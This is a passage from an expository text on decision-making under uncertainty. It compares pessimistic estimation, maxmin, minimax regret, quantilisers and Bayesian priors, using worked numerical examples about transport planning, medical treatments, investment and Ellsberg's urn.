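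The amount to subtract matters a lot. In the earlier case of ten well-studied and ten speculative projects, the highest estimate averaged 1.57 for the well-studied projects and 3.44 for the speculative ones. Subtracting one standard deviation of the noise (0.2 and 2, respectively) leaves 1.37 and 1.44, so the authority would still often choose a speculative project that is probably worse. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 1.17 and −0.56, so it would nearly always choose a well-studied one. A longer list of speculative projects would require a larger subtraction.

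Pessimism has drawbacks. It passes over good treatments that few doctors have tried, so an optimiser that could run new trials would never learn about them. Programs that can experiment often judge options by the upper end of their range instead, because it is worth finding out whether an option is that good. Pessimism also doesn't help with misspecification. If the hospital files never record side effects, the estimate for a common treatment can be wrong even though its $w$ is very small. A worst-case rule can also be extreme when the range of possibilities is wide and nothing in the records can narrow it, as with the government that ignores all its foreign data.

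### The prior inside each rule

A Bayesian can reply that none of these rules avoids choosing a prior. When the transport authority uses maxmin and allows any weights, it evaluates both plans as if traffic were certain to fall. If it fixes the weight on level traffic at 30 per cent and restricts the weight on falling traffic to between 20 and 30 per cent, it chooses as if the weight on falling traffic were 30 per cent.

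Minimax regret has an implicit prior too. The lottery between the two plans that minimises the largest regret is also optimal for a Bayesian who assigns 68 per cent probability to growing traffic, 32 per cent to falling traffic and zero to level traffic. Under those weights both plans have an expected value of 3.05, so she is indifferent between them. This prior would be hard to justify because it treats level traffic as impossible.

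An equal split suits an investor who sees no difference between the assets. If one of two assets will gain 10 and the other nothing, and she has no idea which, an equal split guarantees 5, while a 60:40 split guarantees only 4. A pessimistic learner acts as if its errors were all overestimates. A designer who chooses a quantiliser must think that actions with unusually high estimates are more likely to be harmful than ordinary ones. A Bayesian with that belief could put it in her prior, lower the estimates to match and choose the action that then ranks highest. If she suspects that one of the 100 actions is disastrous but has a high estimate, she may well avoid the top of the original list entirely, while the quantiliser still picks at random from it.

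On this view, the authority should state its doubts and average over them. If it thinks that 20 and 30 per cent are equally good figures for falling traffic, the average is 25 per cent. That gives the bold plan 2.7 and the moderate plan 2.95, so the authority chooses the moderate plan without any special rule. An authority that fears large losses for their own sake can include that aversion in its value function, as Kelly's gambler does.

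The reply is right about single choices, but it goes too far if it implies that each rule contains one fixed prior. No single probability explains the bets people commonly make on Ellsberg's urn. Maxmin explains both bets because it uses a different worst case for each. Bayesians consider this a fault, while supporters of maxmin say it prevents one wrong probability from ruining every choice.

Supporters are also right that a range as a whole is easier to defend than a single number, but the decision may depend on only one end of it. If the chance of level traffic is fixed at 30 per cent, an authority using maxmin builds the tunnels when it puts the chance of falling traffic between 10 and 23 per cent, but not when it puts it between 10 and 24 per cent.
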